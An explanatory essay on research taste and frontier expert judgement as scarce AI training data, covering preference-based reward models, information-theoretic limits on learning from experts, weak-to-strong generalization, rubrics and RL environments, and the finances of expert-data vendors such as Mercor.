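# Frontier expert knowledge and research taste as scarce training data for AI

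## What is research taste, and how can a judgement train a model?

Research taste is skill at deciding what research to do, which includes choosing problems, picking experiments, reading results and dropping dead ends. Scientists have long used the phrase about one another. It now matters to AI companies because they improve a model with a training signal, which is any information that changes the model so that it produces more of some outputs and fewer of others. For everyday tasks, many people can provide this signal by judging which of two outputs is better. Few people can do so for new scientific ideas, unsolved problems and the choice of AI experiments, and it may take years to find out whether they were right. If models trained on existing knowledge can learn to make these judgements, AI research could speed up considerably. Otherwise, companies will have to keep buying them from experts.

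### A choice between two projects

A researcher who works on language models, the programs behind chatbots, might have two proposals and three months to test one of them. The first would combine several components into a system that mimics the removal of knowledge from a model. The second would improve how models estimate their own uncertainty. Afterwards she would know roughly how the proposal she chose turned out, but she would probably never learn how the other would have gone.

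Both proposals come from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a study that randomly assigned research ideas to 43 researchers. Each researcher had three months to turn an idea into experiments and a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from gave the knowledge-removal project 5.3 out of 10 overall and the uncertainty project 2.3.

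Other reviewers had already scored all the ideas as written proposals, and on most measures those scores correlated only weakly with the later ones. One early reviewer called a third proposal, which ended at 4.0, "pretty hard to predict" because everything depended on the experimental results. The later scores are also opinions, though reviewers formed them after seeing results, and 43 small projects on prompting techniques are limited evidence about science in general. Still, these were experienced reviewers judging ideas in their own field that were scoped to take only three months.

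### Taste and execution

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, divide AI research into implementation (writing code, debugging and running experiments) and taste (deciding which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what to conclude from them). The AI researcher Chris Olah makes a similar distinction in the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*. A chemist needs technique to handle vials and pipettes but a different ability to pick a good problem, which Olah thinks is probably harder to develop. The idea is older than AI. In a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2012), the animal pathologist W. I. B. Beveridge wrote that taste plays a role in choosing subjects, recognising promising clues and deciding what to do with few facts.

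Taste covers small decisions as well as large ones. The benchmark project *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is deciding how to work on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own models, describes day-to-day research as largely a series of decisions about what to do next. It also describes how responsibility grows with experience. New employees fix a button that someone else has reported broken, more experienced ones find out why a network slows down, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter.

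In practice the two skills are hard to separate, because a good idea with a bug in the code looks just like a bad idea. Si and colleagues used random assignment to deal with this, and also asked reviewers how faithfully each project had followed its proposal. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the person or model being tested only describes experiments in words, and the same second model always writes and runs the code. They define taste as efficiency. If an expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to reach some score and a model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's taste. This gives a clear number but limits what is measured. The problem is fixed in advance, which excludes strategic taste, and the two researchers deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback.

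### Judgements at the frontier

A *frontier judgement* is a judgement about a question that existing knowledge does not yet settle. Research taste also covers questions with known answers. For example, a supervisor shows good judgement by warning a student that another group has already run the experiment, but a library search would have shown the same thing. Three kinds of frontier judgement matter most for training AI, and they differ in what would eventually show who was right.

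The worth of a scientific idea is the vaguest of them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, make it measurable by defining a paper's potential impact as the citations it can expect to receive, summed over all future years:

$$\text{impact} = C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + \cdots$$

Here $C_1$ is the number of new citations the paper can expect in its first year, $C_2$ the number in its second, and so on indefinitely. By this definition, a good judge can tell which of two papers from the same field and period has the larger total. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead tests whether models anticipate the research that a scientific community goes on to do, and it states that a close match does not imply better research. Citations and the community's later research choices are both proxies for a quality that nobody can measure directly, and their great advantage is that they leave a record.

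Expertise on an unsolved problem is different, since there may be a definite answer at the end. A mathematician who has spent years on a conjecture may sense that a line of attack will fail long before she can show why. A proof checker, software that verifies each step of a formal proof, can confirm a finished proof but can't judge whether an unfinished argument is worth completing. Some fields lack even a definite answer. Baig, Joren and Benton point out in *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgement about AI safety proposals, that safety research often involves forecasting the risks of systems that do not exist yet. Without ground truth (a fact that would show whether a judgement was right), people rely on each other's opinions, and a poor choice of direction can waste a lot of time before anyone notices.

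*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) places the harder decision before the choice of experiments, when a researcher picks which limitation or extension to pursue and no reliable short-term objective exists yet. Many AI experiments finish in hours and end in a score, which researchers can use to rank attempts at a goal but not to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing. Success in a small experiment also may not carry over to a model thousands of times larger.

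### How a model learns

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous quantity of text. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Training uses each prediction to slightly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token becomes more probable.

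*Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with answers that people wrote. To train a model to write better research proposals, an expert could write a few hundred good ones for it to imitate.

In *reinforcement learning* the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics and code, the score can come from a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or software test that involves no opinion. Tong and colleagues note that relying on verifiers limits the method to tasks where a ground truth exists. For other tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name. People compare outputs, a second model learns to score outputs the way those people would, and developers use its scores to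 train the first model. An expert can contribute by recognising a good proposal, without having to write one.

### From one preference to an updated model

Suppose a model writes two research proposals, A and B, for the same request. An expert reads both and picks A. Her choice gives the developers a *preference pair*, which is two outputs with a label marking the better one.

The pair goes to a *reward model*, usually a language model that the developers have altered so that it ends in a single number instead of more text. Say it currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. To compare those scores with the expert's choice, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores:

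$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score gap here is 1, so the reward model's predicted probability that the expert prefers A is 0.73. She did prefer A, so the penalty, or *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.73) ≈ 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the predicted probability of her choice would be 0.27 and the loss would be 1.31.

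Training then lowers the loss by changing the reward model's weights to raise A's score relative to B's. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the expert's choice a low probability. It is proportional to one minus that probability, which is 0.27 if the model already scored A higher and 0.73 if it scored B higher. Because the same weights produce every score, a single choice also shifts the scores of other proposals that resemble A or B. Developers can therefore hope that an expert's choices will improve the scoring of more proposals than the few she has time to read.

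Next the developers use the reward model to train the original model. In the version that Tong and colleagues use, the model writes a group of answers to one request. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four proposals score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best proposal gets an advantage of +1.41, the middle two get zero and the worst gets −1.41. The update makes text like the best proposal more likely and text like the worst less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. After many rounds, the model writes proposals that the reward model predicts experts will prefer.

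Only the differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons can rank two hopeless proposals without indicating that both are hopeless. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book also criticises using one number to represent many qualities. For a research proposal, those would include novelty, feasibility and importance, and an expert who picks proposal A doesn't record which of them decided the choice.

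The value the gap converges to matters more for frontier judgements. If 73 out of 100 experts prefer A, the gap that minimises the average loss is almost exactly 1. The reward model has then learned only how often this panel picks A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) formally describes training as fitting the reward model to human preferences while the ground-truth reward stays unobserved.

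In a study by Si and colleagues, reviewers judging research ideas on paper gave the AI-written ones an average overall score of 5.38 and the human-written ones 4.60. Once the projects were finished, the averages were 3.41 and 3.97. With 43 projects, the later difference is not statistically significant, but the steeper fall in the AI-written ideas' scores is. A reward model trained on the early reviews would have learned to favour the AI-written ideas, while one trained on the later reviews would have tended to favour the human-written ones. Both could have fitted their labels equally well, and no term in the loss depends on whether the expert was right.

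### Scarce labellers and missing ground truth

People who say that expert data is scarce may mean either of two things, and the remedies are not the same.

They may mean that few people can give the label. Perhaps a dozen specialists in the world can tell whether a long argument in some area of geometry is correct. An answer exists, but the specialists' time is hard to get. Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers to assess 135 proposals, alone and then in discussion, and kept 92 preference pairs after filtering out the weaker judgements. By their timetable, this took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour per pair. A company facing this scarcity can pay more (there is now a market for such work), train more specialists, or build a verifier that does part of the checking.

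Or they may mean that nobody yet knows the right label. Hiring more labellers doesn't help then, because the new ones don't know it either. Anthropic gives the example of a drug whose effects over decades of use can't be known before the decades have passed, however much intelligence is applied. Doubling the number of pharmacologists on a panel would only produce twice as many forecasts. Suppose that 70% of a field prefers the proposal that will in fact fail. Going from ten labels to ten thousand would make the estimate of that 70% more precise, and the reward model would learn to favour the wrong proposal more consistently. More labels average out individual slips, but not a mistake that most of the field shares. Experts' forecasts may still be much better than chance, and a model could learn something useful from them.

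Hiring does help in one way, which is paying people to carry out projects and find out what happens instead of guessing, as Si and colleagues did. They needed about 4,400 hours of work to get 43 outcomes, so each outcome took around a hundred times as much labour as one of Baig and colleagues' preferences, even though the projects were small enough to finish in three months. Spending more also speeds up only some kinds of research. Jaffe and Sherburn note that a larger cluster of processors lets a researcher run more experiments per round, whereas more time gives her more rounds in which to learn from the last result. If each experiment depends on the one before, extra staff and hardware can't remove the wait for each result.

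Some ideas never get a ground truth, because researchers pursue one direction and leave the others. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges that a proposal which matches nothing the community later did might still have been valuable. To partly address this, it reports a blinded study in which experts judged the unmatched AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched papers by humans. This is some evidence, but it is still expert opinion about the results of experiments that were never run.

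## Can a model judge better than the people it learned from?

A reward model learns to predict experts' choices, including the wrong ones. This seems to imply that no model can judge a new question better than the people who supplied its data, and a theorem from information theory appears to prove it.

### The argument from information theory

A trained model is calculated from its training data and some random numbers, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The random numbers carry no information about whether, say, a new battery design will work, so anything the model contains about the battery must have come from the data. The model therefore can't settle a question about the battery that the data leave open.

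*Mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, is the average number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Suppose $X$ is the answer to a research question with two equally likely answers, so there is one bit to learn. A decisive experiment supplies the whole bit, but the opinion of an expert who is right 60% of the time supplies only 0.029 bits, because it leaves odds of 60 to 40, or 0.971 bits of uncertainty.

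The *data-processing inequality* covers any case in which one thing depends on another only through a third. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training, with $X$ for the truth, $D$ for the data and $Z$ for the trained model:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what $D$ and $Z$ together reveal about $X$, one starting from the model and the other from the data:

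$$I(X;Z) + I(X;D \mid Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z \mid D)$$

The bar means "for someone who already has". The model was made from the data and irrelevant random numbers, so someone who has the data learns nothing more about the truth from the model, and $I(X;Z \mid D)$ is zero. The remaining term, $I(X;D \mid Z)$, is the information about the truth that training failed to keep, and it can't be negative. The model therefore holds at most as much information about the truth as the data did. If the only data on a question is one expert's opinion, a larger network or longer training run can't extract more than 0.029 bits from it.

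The theorem is sound, but it is about a model and its data, while the sceptic's conclusion is about a model and the people who produced the data. A large body of data can contain more than any one of them could use, and it can also grow.

### Averaging many judges

Suppose 11 judges answer the same two-way question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are:

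$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75$$

With 101 such judges the figure is about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, along with its counterpart for judges who are usually wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right about 25% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse. The verdict of the 11 carries about 0.19 bits, more than six times what one judge supplies, but this doesn't violate the inequality because the data contained all 11 opinions.

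A language model can take such a vote without being told to. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models, with 50 million weights each, to predict the next character in transcripts of human games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models never received the rules, a view of the board or any reward for winning. Each model's rating came from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

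The outcome depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At temperature 1, it picks each move with the probability it learned. If 40% of players find the good move in some position and the rest make various blunders, the model plays the good move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model at this temperature can't beat the best of its sources, at least if all the sources contribute equally. Near temperature 0, the model always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The lower temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions, so a few key moves probably accounted for most of the improvement.

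The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. The stronger players' moves also varied less, so there was less to average. This result is the more relevant one for research taste, because a company that wants to surpass the best judges in a field has already hired people who make few random slips, and those people may well make their remaining mistakes for the same reasons as one another. Zhang and colleagues also say that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

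In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of the vote. They invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew only part of it. A model trained on the writings of 100 experts, each correct on about 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly. The vote works even though each expert is usually wrong, because their errors are spread across many possible wrong answers.

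### When the judges share a mistake

Adding judges helps less when they share errors. Suppose a misleading result that everyone has read leads every judge to the wrong answer on a quarter of questions, and each judge is independently right 80% of the time on the rest. Each is still right 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of the time overall, and the majority of 11 is right 74% of the time, almost the same as before. But a thousand judges reach only 75%, and adding more cannot raise that figure. The panel is unanimous on the misleading questions, so a model trained on its votes would be most confident in those wrong answers.

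Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that something like this is normal in courtrooms and many expert panels. Condorcet's result requires that only the truth links the votes. Jurors who have seen the same evidence don't meet that condition, even if they never speak to one another, and neither do researchers who have read the same papers.

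Replacing the people with several AI models doesn't make the judgments independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although for 98% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

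People tend to write about what they know, which partly solves the problem of shared misconceptions. Chemists may share a misconception about contract law, but lawyers write far more about the subject than chemists do. Abreu and colleagues simulated this too, and a model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. This helps with outsiders' misconceptions but not with mistakes that the specialists make themselves.

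### Weak teachers and strong students

Averaging needs many teachers, but a student can sometimes surpass a single one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the person. The team, at OpenAI, trained the small model on true answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. As a ceiling, they also fine-tuned the larger model on the true answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

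$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to keep its own confident predictions when they contradicted the supervisor's labels raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but over 40% when the two models were closer in size. On the remaining task, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is discouraging because that task is the closest to judging research.

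The extra ability came from the enormous amount of text GPT-4 had already been trained on, and the labels mainly had to indicate which of its abilities the task called for. Burns and colleagues list this as a weakness of their set-up, because the text included many examples of human-level performance on such tasks. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to draw out. The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they copied some of the supervisors' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer.

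Later work has mostly been about which mistakes get through. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective. It also warns that too much training makes the student fit the weak labels' errors, which Burns and colleagues had seen in practice. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it is able to represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one to learn from. (Anthropic has since given the weak-to-strong problem to its own AI agents to work on.)

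Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report the most impressive results in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to read the weak teacher's internal activity and estimate whether each of its labels was correct, then kept only the labels rated most likely to be correct. In one test, the teacher scored 43% on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks and the student scored 74% before any training. Training on unfiltered labels raised the student's score to 75%, while training on either filtered labels or true answers raised it to 81%. The method still needs some ground truth, because the filter learned from questions with known answers. Those questions came from a different benchmark in the same format, and the filter became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. For research judgement, the equivalent would be to train a filter on old questions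 that have since been settled and hope that it still works on open ones.

### Getting more out of what is known

Related facts can also be published separately without anyone putting them together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed medical papers reporting that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others describing unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes. Hardly anyone had connected the two findings. A small clinical trial a few years later supported the link.

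Abreu and colleagues tested a model on connections of this kind, where one simulated expert knew the first fact, another knew the second, and none knew both. The model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules, and more than 60% when it could write out the intermediate step first. So models can combine what separate people know, although these questions never needed more than two facts. The researchers also chose the questions, whereas Swanson had the harder task of noticing that the two literatures were worth comparing.

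Mathematics is a more extreme case. Axioms imply all the theorems that anyone can prove from them, so by the standards of information theory, a mathematician who finds a proof has learned nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to the theory's assumption that whoever holds the data has unlimited computing power. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but turning them into good play took thousands of hours of processor time.

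A simple case from Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, shows how the ceiling can stay fixed while knowledge increases. Someone has hidden an object in one of $n$ boxes, and a searcher has time to open $b$ of them. On average the searcher learns

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b) \text{ bits.}$$

If an object is hidden in one of eight boxes, there are three bits to learn about its location. Opening no boxes gives zero bits, opening four gives two on average, and opening seven gives all three, since an object that isn't in the first seven must be in the last. The searcher learns more by opening more boxes, even though their contents don't change. The data-processing inequality sets the three-bit ceiling but doesn't determine how close a particular searcher will get, so it can't show that human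 experts have already got as close as anyone could. AI models' solutions to open mathematical problems in 2026 are gains from this kind of further searching.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that models have no mechanism for proposing new explanations, although he grants that they are good at finding statistical patterns and are rapidly improving at formal proof. His test case is general relativity, which Einstein developed with very few observations to draw on. Zahavy wrote in January, before most of the year's mathematical results, but those results don't obviously refute him, because he had already accepted that models were getting better at proof. If a model proposed a new physical theory and an experiment then confirmed it, that would be much stronger evidence against his argument.

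### Adding new observations

Experiments change the data themselves. If $S$ is an outside signal, such as a laboratory result or a verifier's verdict, the bound becomes

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

and the new term is whatever the signal reveals that the data did not. Li and colleagues use this to explain why training on model-written text sometimes works very well and sometimes ruins a model. Random sampling produces a variety of candidate answers, which by itself adds no information, and the signal then picks out the good ones. (Strictly speaking, a proof checker's verdict is just another consequence of the axioms. For a model that hasn't worked it out, it serves as new evidence all the same.) They add that the kind of error in the signal matters far more than the amount. Independent errors cancel over many updates, while a consistent bias builds up.

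An AI company might manage with a steadily falling proportion of new evidence, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. In a simple mathematical model by Zenil and colleagues, each round of training mixes a share of outside evidence with the AI model's current estimates. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, even though the last round contained just 1% outside evidence. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error never goes away. The calculation assumes that the evidence reflects the truth; if it is only more expert opinion, the AI model will converge on that opinion.

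### What the record leaves out

Some of what experts know never gets into the data. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. The sociologist Harry Collins found a scientific example in the early 1970s, when several laboratories were trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory he studied managed it from published papers alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser.

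A model may be able to learn some tacit knowledge from experts' choices. An expert who can't explain why one proposal is better than another can still choose the better one, and a preference pair records that choice without an explanation. This may be the best reason to pay for experts' judgements when a model has already read everything they have published. Preference pairs would not have helped much with the laser, though, because part of the knowledge lay in handling the equipment.

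Failures are missing because researchers often don't write them up. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social-science studies and reported in 2014 that those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found nothing. This makes it much harder for a model to learn which projects to back. If 20 groups try method A and two succeed, while four groups try method B and two succeed, the two methods look equally good when only the successes are published. A researcher who has heard about the failures at conferences knows that B worked five times as often. The data-processing inequality applies in full here, so no amount of calculation on the published papers will recover the difference, though a company's logs of its own failed experiments might.

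### Where the sceptical argument still holds

The argument is strongest when known facts don't settle a question and nobody has finished an experiment that would. A model may weigh the existing evidence better than any one expert, but it can't choose between two possibilities that fit the evidence equally well. In practice, the same is true when the answer follows from known facts but only through a calculation nobody can carry out. Quantum mechanics presumably determines whether a given compound is a superconductor, yet for many materials the only way to find out is to make a sample and cool it.

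It also holds for a model guided only by expert opinion when most experts make the same mistake. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that the continents move, and it gained wide acceptance only in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor. A reward model trained on geologists' preferences in 1930 would have scored the idea low. A model that reasoned from the matching fossils and coastlines might have scored it higher, because that evidence was already in print. But that model would have disagreed with nearly every geologist, and until the surveys came in, its developers would have had little way to tell whether its judgment was better than the geologists' or simply wrong.

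Finally, a model can learn from its own verdicts with no outside check. Zenil and colleagues point out that its score may then rise only because it agrees with itself more. Li and colleagues describe a judge that was trained repeatedly on its own outputs and ended up rejecting nearly every answer, although the answers had not changed.

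## What are AI companies paying experts for?

AI companies pay experts a great deal, which suggests that models can't learn everything they need from published knowledge. *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the leading AI labs each spend roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. The figure comes from a June 2025 article by Billy Perrigo in *Time*, so it is more than a year old, and it covers all annotation, from tagging photographs to a surgeon's comments on a treatment plan. Whether any of the money buys judgement beyond current knowledge depends on what the experts provide.

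### From labels to environments

The first data vendors mostly sold simple labels. People in poorer countries drew boxes around pedestrians or marked comments as abusive, usually for low pay. By 2025 the work had changed. Brendan Foody, who runs the data vendor Mercor, says in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (TechCrunch, 2025) that its industry experts can earn as much as $200 an hour for work such as completing forms and drafting reports. Businesses don't want to hand over data that would let a lab automate much of what they do, so the labs hire their former employees.

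Yunzhong He, who researches training and evaluation at the vendor Scale AI, explains the technical side of the change in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, a Chinese podcast interview from October 2026. Reinforcement learning first worked well in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Labs then wanted to use it in fields like medicine and finance, where an answer can be right or wrong but a right one can be written in many ways. He compares this to a history exam, where essays can't be marked against an answer key, but a professor can write a marking scheme for a teaching assistant to apply. In AI training, the marking scheme is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for grading an answer, and the teaching assistant is a second model. That model doesn't need to be especially clever, because the expert who wrote the rubric has already done the hard part.

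According to He, labs soon bought up most of the rubrics that were easy to get. They also wanted models that could do work, not only answer questions about it, so vendors began to sell *reinforcement learning environments*. An environment consists of a task, simulated software to do it in, the tools the model may use and a way to score the result. Buyers disagree about the scoring. Some want rubrics, while Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, relies entirely on programs that check what the model did.

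Among the vendors, Mercor and Handshake began in recruitment and Scale AI in crowdsourcing. Snorkel AI leans more towards research and engineering, and one guess is that it mainly sells environments for coding and using tools. Investors have been enthusiastic. AfterQuery, a newer vendor, announced a valuation of $300 million in April 2026, and by September press reports put it at $3.2 billion.

The other guest, Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed that rubrics were nearly finished, because he thinks there is still far too little work on rubrics for experts' subjective judgements. Yunzhong He replied that he had meant rubrics for checking written answers to knowledge questions, and that demand for those had fallen somewhat but was still large. If Sun is right, labs have bought least of the kind of judgement that research taste depends on.

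### From a lawyer's rubric to a reward

An invented example shows how a rubric changes a model. A vendor asks a lawyer for a realistic problem, and she writes one about a client whose rented office has flooded and who wants to end the lease early. She attaches the lease and the repair records and lists what a good answer should contain, with points for each item. A model then writes four answers, and a grading model goes through each one with the lawyer's list:

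| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the client may leave only after 60 days without a usable office | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Notices that the landlord finished repairs on day 52 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Points out a separate right to reduced rent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises the client to put her complaint in writing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites a court case that does not exist | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
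| **Total** | | **9** | **6** | **5** | **0** |

Dividing by ten gives rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.32, so the method Tong and colleagues use gives advantages of +1.23, +0.31, 0 and −1.54. Training then proceeds as it would with a reward model's scores, although the lawyer has not read any of the four answers.

Unlike a preference pair, a rubric records which qualities matter and whether an answer is good in itself. The lawyer writes it once, and the grading model can apply it to thousands of answers. But she has to choose the criteria before seeing those answers. If one contained a sound argument she had never thought of, the argument would get no credit, and training wouldn't make the model more likely to repeat it. This hardly matters when lawyers already know what a good answer looks like, but on an unsettled question, they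 may not yet be able to write down the most important criterion.

In an environment, the same problem would begin with an email from the client. The model would have to find the lease in a folder, work out the dates, and send the landlord a letter through a simulated mail program. Code could check that the letter went to the right address before the deadline, and a grader could still use the rubric to score its content.

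EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises a guide in which Mercor describes this kind of training, using 1,928 tasks made by specialists to train Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, fewer than 2,000 expert-made tasks can make a large difference. Testing on separate tasks guards against memorised answers but not against practice on very similar tasks. Yunzhong He raises this as a general problem for vendors, because data that closely resembles a benchmark can raise a score without improving much else.

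### How expert-written questions wear out

Phan and colleagues (2025) tried to write an exam that would stay hard for some time. *Humanity's Last Exam*, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, on subjects from ancient inscriptions to advanced mathematics. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. Each question needed a definite answer that its author already knew. The best model in the paper scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

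The two scores make the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. The organisers rejected questions that the models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Tools also help with questions that depend on an obscure fact or a long calculation. In addition, the answer key has mistakes. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers. Even so, in less than two years models went from getting nearly all of the questions wrong to getting most of them right.

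Nobody is supposed to train on the exam itself, but experts write similar questions for use as training data, and those wear out too. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If all eight rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right each time, the chance of a mixed group, which does teach it something, is

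$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 99%, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 8%. Once a model has mastered a question, it can learn almost nothing more from it, and the lab needs a harder one. Some of the industry's revenue therefore comes from replacing mastered questions, and a lab could spend the same amount every year without becoming more dependent on experts.

Newer tests have AI agents complete whole pieces of work. Agents' Last Exam, which Sun works on, covers 55 occupations, and more than 300 experts helped turn projects from their own jobs into its tasks. These tasks will probably stay useful as tests for longer than exam questions, because an agent must get many steps right to complete each one. But a professional has already completed each project, so somebody knows what a good result looks like.

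### Mercor's revenue

Mercor has the most detailed public figures of any vendor. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported, based on the company's financial documents, that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

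*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that report, gives more of the documents' contents. It describes the 70% as growth on the year before, but The Information compared a half year with a full year. According to the summary, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be around $410 million for the half year, and its revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year. These figures fit fairly well with *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), a *New York Times* article from August, which says that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year.

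Mercor announced in November, in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier.

Mercor has told investors that AI start-ups and large companies will together provide more of its revenue than model developers do by 2028, and that model developers will provide less than a third by 2030. The company has a reason to be optimistic in a fundraising document, especially since relying on a few customers worries investors. (Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March and had not resumed it by July.) Even if the forecast is right, labs could spend more with Mercor than they do now. At June's rate they were spending about $1.8 billion a year, and a third of Mercor's revenue would be more than that if the total passed $5.5 billion.

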